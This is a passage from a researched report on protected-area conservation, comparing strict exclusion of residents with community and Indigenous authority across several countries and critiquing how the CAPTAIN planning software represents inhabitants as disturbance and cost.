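The matched studies of Costa Rica and Thailand found less poverty near parks, so the effect on neighbours varies between countries. The Ethiopian household results also combine strict and less strict areas, so they can't separate the harm of keeping people out from the harm of limiting what they farm.

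Only 25 protected areas had enough data for all six outcomes. Twelve did better for nature and worse for people, five did the reverse, five did better on both and three did worse on both. Areas with larger budgets for their size did better for nature but no better for people.

### Strictness in African woodlands

McNicol, Keane and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of strictness more directly in *Protected areas reduce deforestation and degradation and enhance woody growth across African woodlands*. They used satellite radar, which detects the structure of vegetation as well as its extent, to map the carbon in trees and shrubs across seven countries in southern Africa, and compared 2007–2010 with 2015–2018. They sorted each characteristic of the land into bands and compared each protected plot only with unprotected plots in the same band on every characteristic.

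After matching, protected areas had 38% less deforested land and 25% less degraded land. Degraded land is woodland that has been thinned but is still woodland. *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design on estimates of protected area effectiveness* gives a similar matched estimate for Colombia, a 40% reduction in deforestation.

McNicol and colleagues then compared strict areas, such as national parks, with forest reserves and wildlife reserves. After they allowed for location, strict areas did slightly but not meaningfully better overall, and in Tanzania both types of reserve did better than strict areas. They concluded that stricter conservation "is not a prerequisite for preventing deforestation and degradation".

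This is good evidence that a woodland can survive with people in it, but the categories are only a rough guide to who may live in or use a place. McNicol and colleagues had little information about how most of the areas were run, and some wildlife reserves may exclude people as thoroughly as a national park does. They also left out 45% of the protected woodland because no unprotected land was remote enough to compare with it. This matters less than it sounds, because excluding people makes little difference to land that few people can reach.

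A bigger problem is that carbon is a poor measure of wildlife. Elephants feed on trees, so a reserve could gain carbon by losing its elephants. The wider literature has a similar bias. *Do Protected Areas Matter?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 629 results from 31 studies and found that 90% of the ecological results were favourable, compared with 59% of the social ones. But 89% of the ecological results measured forest cover, and studies with statistically significant results were more likely to appear in high-impact journals.

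### The grazing ban at Keoladeo

Keeping people out can also damage the place it is meant to protect. Keoladeo, a wetland of about 29 square kilometres in the Indian state of Rajasthan, is an important wintering ground for waterbirds. Maharajas once kept it for duck shooting, and villagers had grazed buffalo and cattle there for generations. India's wildlife law of 1972 bans grazing in all national parks. After scientists from the Bombay Natural History Society and others pressed for Keoladeo to become a national park, the authorities banned grazing there from 1 October 1982. According to India Environment Portal's *Bird brained decisions*, seven people died in a protest against the ban.

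Buffalo had been keeping down knotgrass (*Paspalum distichum*), a grass that grows in shallow water. IUCN's *Keoladeo National Park* (2025) reports that by 1984 knotgrass dominated nearly the whole wetland. For *Vegetation dynamics and seed banks of a monsoonal wetland* (1991), Middleton, van der Valk and colleagues surveyed more than 600 one-metre squares in March 1984 and again in March 1985, and found that knotgrass covered about half the marsh. In June 1985 bulldozers cleared one area. Nine months later knotgrass covered less than 1% of the cleared ground and 49% of the rest. Total plant cover was similar in both areas, but algae and a floating plant called water snowflake had taken over much of the cleared one.

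Middleton clipped four plant species at different water depths and found that knotgrass usually died when clipped underwater. The same happened in a field trial at Keoladeo. Buffalo feeding in shallow water crop plants in much the same way, which helps explain why they mattered. Together with the timing, this makes a convincing case that the ban caused the spread, although none of these studies compares Keoladeo with a similar wetland where grazing continued.

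The effect on birds is less clear. The park's most famous visitor, the Siberian crane, feeds on underground tubers. *The case of the vanishing Siberian cranes* (Jacob, 1993) reports the field director's view that knotgrass obstructed the plants that produce these tubers. But the cranes had been declining since the 1960s, when buffalo still grazed in the park, and the paper also mentions pesticides, hunting on the migration route and a possible move to another lake. IUCN notes that some waterbirds favour areas with knotgrass and others avoid them.

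The park eventually let villagers back in to harvest the weed from April to July. Jacob reports that the weed had increased fivefold between 1983 and 1986, and that its growth slowed considerably once villagers could harvest it. Villagers have since helped remove water hyacinth and invasive catfish too. The park's biggest problems are now a shortage of water and an invasive thorny shrub that arrived before the ban, so the ban did not cause all of the park's problems.

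Current Conservation's *Cattle and Conservation at Bharatpur* argues that the mistake at Keoladeo was to apply a general rule that cattle are harmful without studying the park itself. Overgrazing does threaten many Indian parks, so a planner with accurate data from those parks could have made the same mistake at Keoladeo.

### Fire and the end of Indigenous burning

Ungrazed grass also fed repeated wildfires at Keoladeo. The same can happen on a much larger scale where governments stop Indigenous people from burning the land.

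The Karuk and Yurok people of northern California traditionally set fires to clear trails, reduce pests and encourage acorns, berries and basket materials. In *Land management explains major trends in forest structure and composition*, Knight, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reconstructed about 3,000 years of forest history around two lakes in the region. They estimated the weight of living trees from pollen in the lake sediment, and tracked fires through charcoal and scars in tree rings.

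Between 1700 and 1900, the typical gap between fires that scarred at least two of the sampled trees was 7 years at Fish Lake and 12 years at Lake Ogaromtoc. Before colonisation, the median weight of living trees was 128 tonnes per hectare at Fish Lake and 104 at Lake Ogaromtoc. By 2008, it was over 250 at Fish Lake and over 300 at Lake Ogaromtoc. One Karuk elder said, "We never had this much fuel on the ground."

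Authorities also suppressed fires started by lightning, so the end of Indigenous burning can't explain the whole increase. To find the human contribution, Knight and colleagues looked at the Little Ice Age, a cool, wet period that began about 750 years ago. If climate had determined the forest's density, the forest should have become denser. At Fish Lake it instead became more open, and the amount of charcoal rose. This is fairly strong evidence that people were shaping the forest, though it doesn't show how much of the burning they did.

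A planner that scored this forest by its timber or stored carbon would rate the past century a success, even though the risk of a severe fire grew.

The consequences of disrupting Aboriginal burning in Australia have differed by region. A study led by Michela Mariani found that shrubs spread in the south-east after colonists prevented Aboriginal people from burning, and the University of Wollongong says that this led to more intense fires. In the north, according to *Origins Under the Blowtorch*, settlers replaced Aboriginal burning with practices that made fires much more frequent. *Population collapse of a Gondwanan conifer follows the loss of Indigenous fire regimes* reports that scientific knowledge of what Indigenous burning achieved is patchy and often depends on ambiguous historical accounts. It would be a mistake to assume that bringing back burning would help everywhere.

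### Displaced clearing and lost informants

A park can look more effective than it is when people clear forest somewhere else instead, which researchers call leakage. As a precaution, studies commonly leave a ring of land around each park out of the comparison. Jago and colleagues used a 10 km ring, and *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover and forest carbon stocks* did the same. This stops clearing just outside the boundary from distorting the comparison group, but it also leaves that clearing out of the estimate.

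Suppose farmers turned away from the invented park above cleared 8 of the 160 km² lost near roads outside it. Without the park, people would have cleared 19% of the land near those roads rather than 20%, and the area inside its boundary would have lost 37 km² rather than 38. So the park saved 18 km² inside its boundary but caused 8 km² of clearing outside it. The net saving is 10 km², about half what the matched comparison suggested.

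Leakage isn't inevitable. In Sumatra between 1990 and 2000, the deforestation rate was 7.4 percentage points higher in the zones around protected areas than in equivalent forest inside them, and 24 points higher in the landscape beyond those zones. If most of the clearing had moved to the surrounding zones, they should have lost forest faster than the landscape beyond. The food losses in Ethiopia also suggest that displacement there was incomplete, since families who could easily farm elsewhere would have lost less.

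Eviction also removes people who might notice smoke or a stranger well before a patrol does. In India Environment Portal's *Beware of the developers*, Subrata Sinha, who directed a wetland institute in Calcutta, says that India's floodplain wetlands are too numerous and too spread out to conserve without local cooperation. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, so it is hard to know how much information a typical park loses. The loss probably depends on where the park's neighbours live and how the park treats them, since a villager fined for collecting firewood has little reason to report a poacher.

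### Where strict exclusion has the strongest case

Strict exclusion makes most sense when a population is small and poachers can sell what they take. Suppose a reserve has 60 rhinos and the population would otherwise grow by 5% a year, or three animals. If poachers kill three a year, the population stops growing, and if they kill more, it shrinks. Guards don't have time to find out what each stranger intends, so a rule that nobody may enter makes their decisions much easier. The satellite studies don't count against this, because they measured vegetation, and a finding that strictness makes little difference to trees may not hold for rhinos.

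Intense pressure from outside is another good reason for strong protection. McNicol and colleagues found that protected areas made more difference on land that suited cash crops, where there was more clearing to prevent. But the threat may come from commercial farmers or loggers, who can be banned without removing the residents. The case for excluding everyone is stronger if guards can't tell residents from outsiders, or if residents have joined the trade, as some Batwa leaders have joined the charcoal trade at Kahuzi-Biega.

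Some places can't withstand even light use. On a small island where birds nest, for example, one visit at the wrong time might make them abandon their eggs. Total closure is reasonable there, and it may only need to last for the breeding season.

Jago and colleagues asked 37 Ethiopian conservation professionals how to make the country's protected areas work better. Stronger policy and law enforcement tied with stronger community engagement as the most popular answer, with 26 votes each. Park managers can pursue both if guards concentrate on commercial poaching and large-scale clearing, but that is difficult when the law makes everyone inside the boundary an offender.

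## What happens when residents hold the authority

Residents who hold authority over a protected area can keep using it and are hard to evict. Whether nature does as well under their control depends partly on how much authority they actually have. "Community-based conservation" can mean anything from a seat at a public meeting to ownership of the land.

### Five arrangements, from consultation to land title

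In 1992 the political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom divided property in a shared resource into separate rights: to enter it, to take things from it, to make rules for its use, to exclude other people, and to sell or lease any of these. A community can hold some rights without the others. The table shows typical versions of five arrangements, though real agreements vary a lot.

| Arrangement | Who may use the land | Who can exclude others | Who monitors | Who decides |
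|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Whoever the state permits | The state | State rangers | The state, after hearing residents |
| Shared revenue | Whoever the state permits; residents receive money | The state | State rangers | The state; residents may choose how to spend their share |
| Joint management | Residents, within an agreed plan | The state and residents together | Rangers and residents | A joint body, often with a state veto |
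| Community concession | Residents, until the contract ends | Residents, with state backing | Residents, with outside audits | Residents, within the contract's terms |
| Full land title | Residents | Residents | Residents | Residents, within national law |

Uganda pays a fifth of its national park entry fees to neighbouring communities. A family that gets some of this money but can't enter the forest is compensated but still excluded. In Peru, the national park agency runs communal reserves jointly with Indigenous organisations. In Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, village organisations hold 25-year concessions to harvest timber and palm leaves on land the state owns, so they depend on the government to renew the concessions.

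Indigenous peoples in Brazil have close to full title to their territories. The 1988 constitution gives them inalienable rights to the land, but the federal government still legally owns it and controls the minerals underneath. Quilombola communities, whose members identify as descendants of enslaved Afro-Brazilians, can own their land privately and collectively.

### Ostrom's design principles

The usual argument against community control comes from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Suppose 15 households share a pasture. One more cow earns its owner 10 and does 15 worth of damage, which all the households share equally. The owner bears only 1 of the damage and so gains 9 overall, but the group as a whole loses 5. If every household reasons this way, they ruin the pasture. Hardin concluded that only the state or private owners could prevent this.

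Ostrom looked for communities that had avoided this outcome, and found some that had managed their own pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations, in some cases centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight features that the lasting systems tended to share and the failed ones tended to lack.

1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
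3. Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government accepts the users' right to organise.
8. In large systems, local groups belong to wider bodies that handle problems too big for one village.

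Monitoring and penalties change the herder's calculation. If neighbours catch half of all extra cows and the fine is 20, the expected fine is 10, and adding a cow now leaves its owner 1 worse off. Neighbours can often monitor with less effort than rangers because they are already at the pasture. The ban at Kahuzi-Biega had almost none of these features. The Batwa had no part in making the rules, and no court would hear their complaint.

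Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of the principles in 2010 and found them well supported. Most of this evidence came from case studies, though, and comparing successful villages with failed ones can't rule out that trust among villagers produced both the good rules and the healthy forest.

*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, reports an experiment on one principle, community monitoring. Researchers randomly chose 400 communities in six countries to start monitoring a shared resource and compared them with 347 that did not. The resource was forest in Liberia, Peru and Uganda, groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, and surface water in China. Trained, paid local monitors reported what they saw to their neighbours for about a year. Monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased people's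 knowledge of it and satisfaction with it, all by modest amounts.

The effects of community monitoring were largest where overuse was worst, according to Purohit's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a summary for the research network that coordinated the trials. In five countries, at least 80% of the chosen communities monitored in every quarter. Uptake was much lower in Brazil, where the partner organisations had less presence and the sensors didn't work everywhere. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, meaning people's willingness to help protect the resource and their disapproval of those who damage it. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

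The Peruvian trial is closest to what most people picture as conservation, because the threat came from outsiders. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) describes a programme that sent Indigenous communities satellite alerts of forest clearing and paid members to patrol in response. The researchers randomly assigned 39 of 76 communities to the programme. Forest loss was 52% lower in those communities in the first year and 21% lower in the second, with the largest reductions where the threats were greatest.

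These trials are strong evidence that resident monitoring helps, even when an outside organisation introduces it. But they gave communities no new rights over the land, only information, training and pay.

### Effects on forests

Nobody has randomly assigned land rights on this scale, so the evidence on residents' authority comes mostly from matched comparisons. *Socio-economic and environmental trade-offs in Amazonian protected areas and Indigenous territories* (den Braber, Oldekop and colleagues, 2024) uses 5,545 census tracts to compare places in the Brazilian Amazon that gained protection between 2000 and 2010 with similar places that did not. It distinguishes strict protected areas, sustainable-use areas (where people may harvest resources) and Indigenous territories.

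| Type of protection | Deforestation, compared with matched unprotected land | Growth in household income, compared with the same land |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 54% less | 59% larger |
| Sustainable use | 47% less | no detectable difference |
| Indigenous territory | 69% less | 25% smaller |

They then compared each type with particular uses of land. Indigenous territories had between 48% and 83% less deforestation than farming areas and sparsely populated land, and 63% less than places with new licensed mines. Sustainable-use areas had much less deforestation than land under larger farms, but not detectably less than areas where most farms were smaller than 10 hectares. This suggests that designating a reserve saves little forest where the alternative is very small farms, although it may stop larger farms from buying up the small ones later.

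The main satellite record that den Braber and colleagues used includes only losses of old-growth forest in patches of at least 6.25 hectares. It leaves out small clearings and the regrowth that shifting cultivators cut, which could bias the comparison in favour of Indigenous land. Their conclusions held when they used finer data, so the omissions probably don't explain the result.

In the Peruvian Amazon, communal reserves, where authority is shared, saved the most forest. Paredes and Eckhardt (2026), in *Causal inference in conservation policy*, studied 14 protected areas that the government had created before 2001. They compared one-kilometre squares just inside each boundary with squares just outside it, since land on the two sides should be similar in most other ways. Between 2001 and 2023, communal reserves saved 3.8 hectares of forest per square kilometre within 1 km of the boundary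 and 7.5 hectares within 10 km, while national parks saved 1.2 and 2.5 hectares.

One reason to be careful with this ranking is that the narrower comparison used only 318 squares for communal reserves, against 4,380 for national parks. Another is that pressure on the land differs between the areas. Manu National Park showed no significant effect, probably because it faces little pressure, while Tingo María, a small national park under heavy pressure, saved between 5.7 and 9 hectares per square kilometre. This is at least as much as the communal reserves saved, so the differences between categories may partly reflect where the areas are.

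Pacheco and Meyer's 2022 study of all of Brazil, *Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts*, seems less favourable to communities at first. It mainly tested how reliably each kind of land tenure reduced the conversion of forest to farmland, repeating a matched comparison for up to 49 combinations of region and period between 1985 and 2018. Strict protection reduced deforestation in 88% of comparisons with untitled public land, and sustainable-use areas did so in 76.5%. Pacheco and Meyer called the effects of Indigenous and community tenure ambiguous because only 58% to 60% of comparisons showed a reduction.

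That lower figure covers both Indigenous and quilombola land, and it pools comparisons with untitled land and with private land. When Pacheco and Meyer compared Indigenous land alone with untitled land, Indigenous land reduced deforestation in 76.5% to 83% of cases, depending on how they weighted the cases. That makes it about as reliable as sustainable-use protection and slightly less reliable than strict protection. But sustainable-use areas achieved the largest reduction of any regime in 41% of cases, compared with 26.5% for strict areas.

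Results for quilombola land were the least reliable across Brazil but the strongest in the Amazon. Private land also did unusually well there, possibly because the law requires Amazonian landowners to keep much more of their forest than landowners elsewhere. The clearest finding was that untitled public land, which has no recognised holder, had about 12% to 23% more deforestation than land under the other regimes. This fits Ostrom's first principle.

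Under a 1993 law, Nepal's government hands patches of national forest to groups of local users, who set harvesting rules and keep the income, while the state still owns the land. The country has more than 18,000 of these community forests. In 2019 Johan Oldekop and colleagues compared subdistricts that had community forests with similar ones that did not, and estimated that the forests had reduced deforestation by 37% and poverty by 4.3%. Larger and older community forests reduced deforestation more, and those in very poor places reduced it less.

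### Effects on income and welfare

The Brazilian income figures probably overstate the disadvantage of Indigenous territories, but the disadvantage is real. A census records wages and sales more easily than fish, game or garden crops, so a family that gets most of its food from the forest can look poorer than it is. Unrecorded food can't explain everything, because literacy also rose less in Indigenous territories than in areas where small farms dominated. But inequality was lower in Indigenous territories than in areas of small or very small farms. Den Braber and colleagues argue that governments should combine land rights with development programmes and easier access to existing social support.

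The large income gain around strict areas, like the gains in the household surveys discussed earlier, leaves out anyone who had to move away.

In Peru, Paredes and Eckhardt studied households in the buffer zones around protected areas, where the law restricts farming and logging less severely than inside the areas themselves. Within 1 km of the buffer's edge, monthly income per person around strictly protected areas was lower by 1.2 times the poverty line. Around areas that allow some harvesting, they found no clear loss of income, although spending was lower in some comparisons. The survey didn't record income from ecotourism or carbon payments, so it may have missed some benefits.

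The gains from African programmes can be modest. *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation* summarises a study of collective resource management in Tanzania, which found slightly better food security but no change in the measures of wealth or health. A study of Namibia found better health, but school attendance in participating communities lagged behind attendance elsewhere.

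### What the large reviews found

In 2016 Oldekop and colleagues combined 171 published studies of 165 protected areas around the world. Areas with good social outcomes were more likely to report good conservation outcomes. Both kinds of outcome were more likely under joint management and where projects gave local people more power, reduced economic inequality, and kept cultural and livelihood benefits.

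A later review by Dawson, Coolsaet and colleagues (2021), *The role of Indigenous peoples and local communities*, focused on who was in control in 169 publications that reported effects on both nature and people. It counted a case as locally controlled if residents' own institutions had a central role, so this group included 37 cases of shared governance as well as 22 with more complete local control.

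| Reported outcome | Local control (59 cases) | External control (102 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Good for nature and people | 56% | 16% |
| Good for nature, bad for people | 3% | 18% |
| Bad for nature, good for people | 8% | 2% |
| Bad for both | 3% | 34% |
| More complex | 29% | 30% |

The effect on nature was clearly good in 59% of the locally controlled cases and 33% of the externally controlled ones, so the gap remains large even if residents' welfare isn't counted.

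However, this is a tally of what other researchers reported, and it doesn't adjust for location or for how well organised a community was beforehand. The researchers also measured different things. Half of the studies of local control considered culture, politics and relationships as well as income, compared with 30% of the studies of external control. This difference probably didn't create the gap, because the broader studies were much more likely to find harm from external control.

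In *Is it just conservation?*, Dawson, Coolsaet and colleagues (2024) reviewed 648 studies and sorted residents' roles on a scale from exclusion to recognised autonomy. For 170 of the studies, they compared these roles with ecological outcomes. Outcomes were better where residents were equal partners or had primary control than where they were one stakeholder among many, which is a reason to doubt that consultation alone is enough.

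### How community arrangements fail

The members of a community rarely all have the same interests. When a lodge or a donor pays a village committee, the members who control the account can keep much of the money. Suppose a lodge pays 50,000 dollars a year to a village of 500 households, or 100 dollars each, and elephants from the reserve eat 80 dollars' worth of maize per household. The average household is 20 dollars better off. If committee members keep half the payment, only 50 dollars per household is left, and an ordinary household is 30 dollars worse off. Most of the village then has a reason to want the elephants gone. In Madagascar, the costs of community projects have often fallen on poorer households while local elites or outsiders took much of the benefit.

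Unfair payments can also backfire. Dawson and colleagues describe a Mexican reserve that compensated farmers for livestock killed by predators. Farmers came to see the scheme as opaque and unfair, and killed more jaguars in retaliation.

Even benefits that everyone shares honestly can be too small, because people will organise only if they expect the benefits to outweigh the meetings, patrols and lost harvests. A fishery in Velondriake, in south-west Madagascar, shows how a profitable first step that requires little sacrifice can help. *Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures* recounts how villages temporarily closed some octopus grounds, then banned destructive fishing methods and created six permanent reserves, which they enforced themselves. The closures may not have caused all of this, but a similar pattern followed periodic closures in Vanuatu and Indonesia.

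Governments may also hand over authority only on paper, giving residents a committee and a management plan while officials keep the budget and the power to overrule them. Sometimes residents get more work but no real power. Paredes and Eckhardt found the best forest results in communal reserves, but they cite a warning that joint management in Peru can shift an unequal share of responsibilities onto Indigenous communities. Authority can also return too late to be of immediate use. By the time the Yurok regained control of land in California, discrimination had weakened their forest institutions, and mining and logging had broken up the forest.

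Finally, some threats are too strong for residents to resist alone. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes divers in Mexico's Gulf of California who set up and guarded their own marine reserves. The divers solved Hardin's problem of overuse among themselves, and shellfish numbers rose quickly. But news of the recovery attracted poachers from outside, and the divers had no effective government support to keep them out. Stocks fell, and local people stopped following the rules too.

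*Evaluating the ability of community-protected forests in Cambodia to prevent deforestation* (Singh, Evans and colleagues, 2018) used satellite images and aerial laser scans to track six community-protected forests from 2012 to 2015. These forests lost less cover than the wider landscape, though this wasn't a matched comparison. But the lower layers of all six suffered more damage because people were illegally removing valuable trees one at a time, which a satellite map of forest cover alone would not have shown.

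Community forests can also depend on outside help that may disappear. After a political crisis in Madagascar disrupted central support, community-managed forests suffered more than state-run ones. Ostrom's last two principles address these failures by calling for a government that recognises the community's rules and helps with threats too large for the village to handle alone.

### The claim that 80% of biodiversity is on Indigenous land

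Many campaigners, journalists and official reports have said that Indigenous peoples protect 80% of the world's remaining biodiversity. In 2024 Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, including Indigenous authors, published a correction in *Nature*. They found the figure in hundreds of documents and traced it to policy statements from the early 2000s, but there was no data to support it.

The figure isn't even a rough estimate, because biodiversity includes genes, species and ecosystems, which don't add up to a total that anyone could divide by territory. Scientists haven't described most species, let alone mapped them. Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues worried that a false number would make it easier to dismiss the good evidence for Indigenous conservation.

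Key Biodiversity Areas are sites that matter globally for the survival of species and ecosystems. Mapped Indigenous lands contain 28% of their total land area, according to *Extent, characteristics and policy applications of Key Biodiversity Areas*. That is close to what one would expect from area alone, since Indigenous peoples manage or have rights over roughly a quarter of the world's land. A matched analysis of sites without formal protection found less tree loss inside Indigenous lands than outside. Losses were lowest in formally protected areas, whether or not those areas were on Indigenous land.

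### Authority or a favourable location?

Remoteness may explain some of these results, as it does for parks. Pacheco and Meyer found that in most Brazilian regions, Indigenous reserves are further from cities and at higher elevations than the average piece of land. When they compared Indigenous with private land, the matched plots resembled the wider population of plots closely enough to support a general conclusion in only 17% of cases. Matching also cannot adjust for how well a community cooperates, because nobody recorded it.

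A better test compares the same place before and after its legal status changes. In 2017, Allen Blackman and colleagues published such a test for the Peruvian Amazon, using satellite data on forest damage in Indigenous communities that received land titles between 2002 and 2005. Titling reduced clearing by more than three-quarters over the year a community received its title and the year after. The communities' distance from roads and cities can't explain such a sudden change. However, two years is a short period, and some of the effect could come from the official attention that accompanies a title.

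In a similar 2020 study in Brazil, Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi compared land on either side of the borders of Indigenous territories, before and after the president's final approval gave the residents full property rights. Deforestation was lower inside the border only where residents had those rights. Full rights also make it easier for residents to call on the federal government to remove invaders, so the benefit may come from state backing as much as from local decisions. The collapse of the reserves in the Gulf of California suggests that residents need both state backing and the authority to make local decisions.

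This is fairly good evidence that authority matters in itself, at least for forests in the Amazon. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, and very little of it concerns hunted animals. Secure rights, the power to keep outsiders out and government support for that power are most consistently linked with good results. Monitoring by residents has the best experimental evidence, but its effects are modest. Benefits that exceed residents' costs and reach ordinary households also seem important, but their effect is harder to isolate. Brittain, Alatorre and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enabling conditions for conservation on Indigenous and community lands* that studies of conservation outcomes frequently leave out the conditions that help or hinder communities.

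There is also no good evidence that each step towards full title improves results. Peru's best results came from joint management, and Nepal's came from forests that the state still owns. Results may depend most on whether residents can change the rules or only comment on them.

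## Planning software that counts people as disturbance and cost

Residents can share authority over a protected area only if its planners know they exist. Much conservation planning now starts with software that divides a region into squares and ranks them, often before any planner has visited. The ranking of inhabited squares depends on how the developers chose to represent the people living there.

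CAPTAIN, short for Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence, is a useful example because its developers publish their formulas. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (2026), Silvestro, Goria and colleagues used it to choose land for restoration, first in simulated landscapes and then, as a proof of concept, with data from the Atlantic Forest of eastern South America. The study did not relocate anyone. Four of its eight authors co-founded a company, Captain Technologies, so they have an interest in the software's success.

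### How CAPTAIN chooses land

CAPTAIN uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries many courses of action in a simulation and learns to choose those that earn a higher score, called the reward.

At each step the agent receives 16 numbers about each map square, or cell. Two measure human disturbance in the cell and around it, and two measure how much carbon the land could still gain. Six count species at risk in the cell and its surroundings, and five count species that no restored cell contains yet. The last is the cost of restoring the cell. A small neural network uses these numbers to rank the cells, and the agent restores the top 100. After 30 steps it has restored about 30% of the land, in line with an international target for 2030.

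Choosing cells is all the agent can do. Restoring a cell sets its disturbance to zero at once, after which plants regrow and spread in from neighbouring cells. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = w_C × carbon + w_X × biodiversity + w_ε × budget

The carbon term is the share of carbon lost to human disturbance that is regained. The biodiversity term is the share of each species' population that lies inside restored cells, weighted by how close the species is to extinction. The weights run from 1 for a species of least concern to 64 for a critically endangered one, and add up to 121. Restoring cells that hold 30% of a critically endangered species adds 0.3 × 64/121, or 0.1587, while the same share of a species of least concern adds 0.0025. The budget term is 1 minus the cost divided by a reference budget.

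Silvestro and colleagues trained five versions, each with a weight of 0.5 on the budget and the other 0.5 split differently between carbon and biodiversity. The version with no weight on biodiversity lowered the extinction risk of 30% of species. A weight of 0.1 on biodiversity raised that share to more than 70%, with a modest loss of carbon. A small weight on residents' interests might likewise steer a plan away from many homes with little harm to wildlife, but none of the five versions included one.

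### How people enter the model

The model represents people as disturbance and as cost. Disturbance can be any human activity, including settlements, roads, farming and logging. For the Atlantic Forest, Silvestro and colleagues gave forest and grassland a disturbance score of 0, young regrown forest 0.3, plantations 0.5, cultivated land 0.7 and urban areas 1. The score for cultivated land does not depend on what the farmer grows or how carefully.

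In this model, human activity counts as disturbance, which can only reduce a species' population. At each step, the software multiplies the population in a cell by 1 − (sensitivity × disturbance), where both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and then adds growth and new arrivals. A species with a sensitivity of 0.5 loses 35% of its plants on cultivated land before any regrowth. The buffalo grazing at Keoladeo and the fires that the Karuk set could therefore only count as damage. The software also measures lost carbon against a chosen baseline, a "natural state" without human disturbance.

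The cost of a cell can include buying the land, reintroducing species and "displacing or removing the cause of disturbance". That could happen without eviction, since a logging company might agree to sell, and the software could also model a partial reduction in disturbance that let people stay. But if the cause is a village, the model can record its residents' losses only as part of this cost.

The simulations do have one safeguard. Silvestro and colleagues barred the agent from the most expensive 5% of cells, partly to represent inhabited places that nobody could reasonably move. However, the rule depends on price, so it doesn't protect a village on cheap land.

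For the Atlantic Forest, Silvestro and colleagues excluded urban areas and estimated cost from travel time to the nearest town, elevation and crop value. A poor farmer's land tends to look cheap by crop value because its crops sell for little, and a crop map leaves out grazing and gathering. The researchers acknowledge that these are rough approximations and that real planning would need better cost data and property boundaries.

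Errors in such data could decide whether a particular village is in the plan. When Silvestro and colleagues added random errors to the carbon and cost estimates, the lowest average overlap between the areas chosen in different runs fell from 74% to 51%.

### When the cheapest land is inhabited

A hypothetical case applies the reward formula to two cells, each holding 30% of a critically endangered species. One is home to people with no recorded title and would cost 0.1 to restore, because the planner budgets nothing for their land. The other belongs to a company and would cost 0.5. The reference budget is 1, and biodiversity and budget each have a weight of 0.5, as in CAPTAIN's biodiversity-focused version. The table omits terms that would be the same for both cells.

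| | Inhabited cell | Company land |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity term | 0.1587 | 0.1587 |
| Cost | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Budget term | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The cells are equally good for wildlife, so the software selects the inhabited one only because it costs less. It costs less because the residents have no legal title to the land.

One remedy is a cost term that prices the residents' loss and adds it to the cost of the cell. The choice reverses only if that price is above 0.4, four times the recorded cost of restoring the cell. Someone has to set the price that high, and a planner who uses the market value of the houses and crops will probably set it far lower.

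A price that protects people in one case can also fail in another. Suppose the planner prices the loss at 0.5, which is enough to save the village above. If the inhabited cell instead held 60% of the species, it would score 0.36, against 0.33 for the company land, and the agent would select the village again. The price would have to exceed 0.56 to prevent this. The price needed to protect residents rises with the share of the species in their cell.

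A hard constraint removes the inhabited cell from the list regardless of its score. In this example, the same wildlife gain then costs an extra 0.4 of the budget, which could have paid for restoration elsewhere. A blanket ban on inhabited cells would also prevent a family from selling if it wanted to. But the constraint holds however rare the species is, so it is the safer choice where the alternative is forced removal.

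### What the developers propose

Silvestro and colleagues write that final decisions about CAPTAIN's plans also depend on the interests and support of Indigenous and local communities, whose needs and knowledge planners should include. They suggest offering the agent only sites that are actually available, adding constraints from the land's custodians, and using only species that suit the place. The first two are hard constraints, and either could protect the village in the example if its residents had a say in setting it, but the published runs included neither.

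In a companion proposal, *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues admit that CAPTAIN "currently still lacks an effective way to integrate local realities". They would add a reward for local approval, weighted by a number α that sets how much it counts relative to the biological targets. Residents could compare pairs of plans, mark hunting grounds or sacred sites on a map, or answer surveys that the software converts into numbers.

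The proposal accounts for disagreement within communities by choosing the plan under which the least satisfied group does best. Suppose one plan satisfies three groups at levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another satisfies each of them at 0.5. The proposed rule would choose the second plan, even though the first has the higher average. This addresses the problem of local elites taking most of the benefit, at least if the planners have identified every group.

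The developers plan to test the software first on language models playing local people, and stress that these simulations can't replace real consultation. They have not yet tried the method with a community. The method's main weakness is that α works like the price in the two-cell example. A community's refusal becomes a number, and a large enough gain for wildlife can outweigh it unless the planner also adds a constraint.

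### Residual reserves

Planning software often has the opposite tendency and selects areas that few people use. A residual reserve is a protected area where species already faced little human impact, usually because few people wanted to use it. It displaces hardly anyone, but it may also do little for wildlife. *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves* (Fleury, O'Hara and colleagues, 2026) attributes such reserves partly to politics, since governments with an area target and a deadline look for land or sea that nobody will fight over.

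Planning software is commonly used to find the cheapest set of map squares that contains, for example, 30% of every species' range. Human activity makes a square more expensive, so the software meets its targets elsewhere if it can. *A practice-led assessment of landscape restoration potential in a biodiversity hotspot* found that the most cost-effective restoration sites were inside existing protected areas. Restoring them would probably place few new burdens on local people, but would also bring them few direct benefits.

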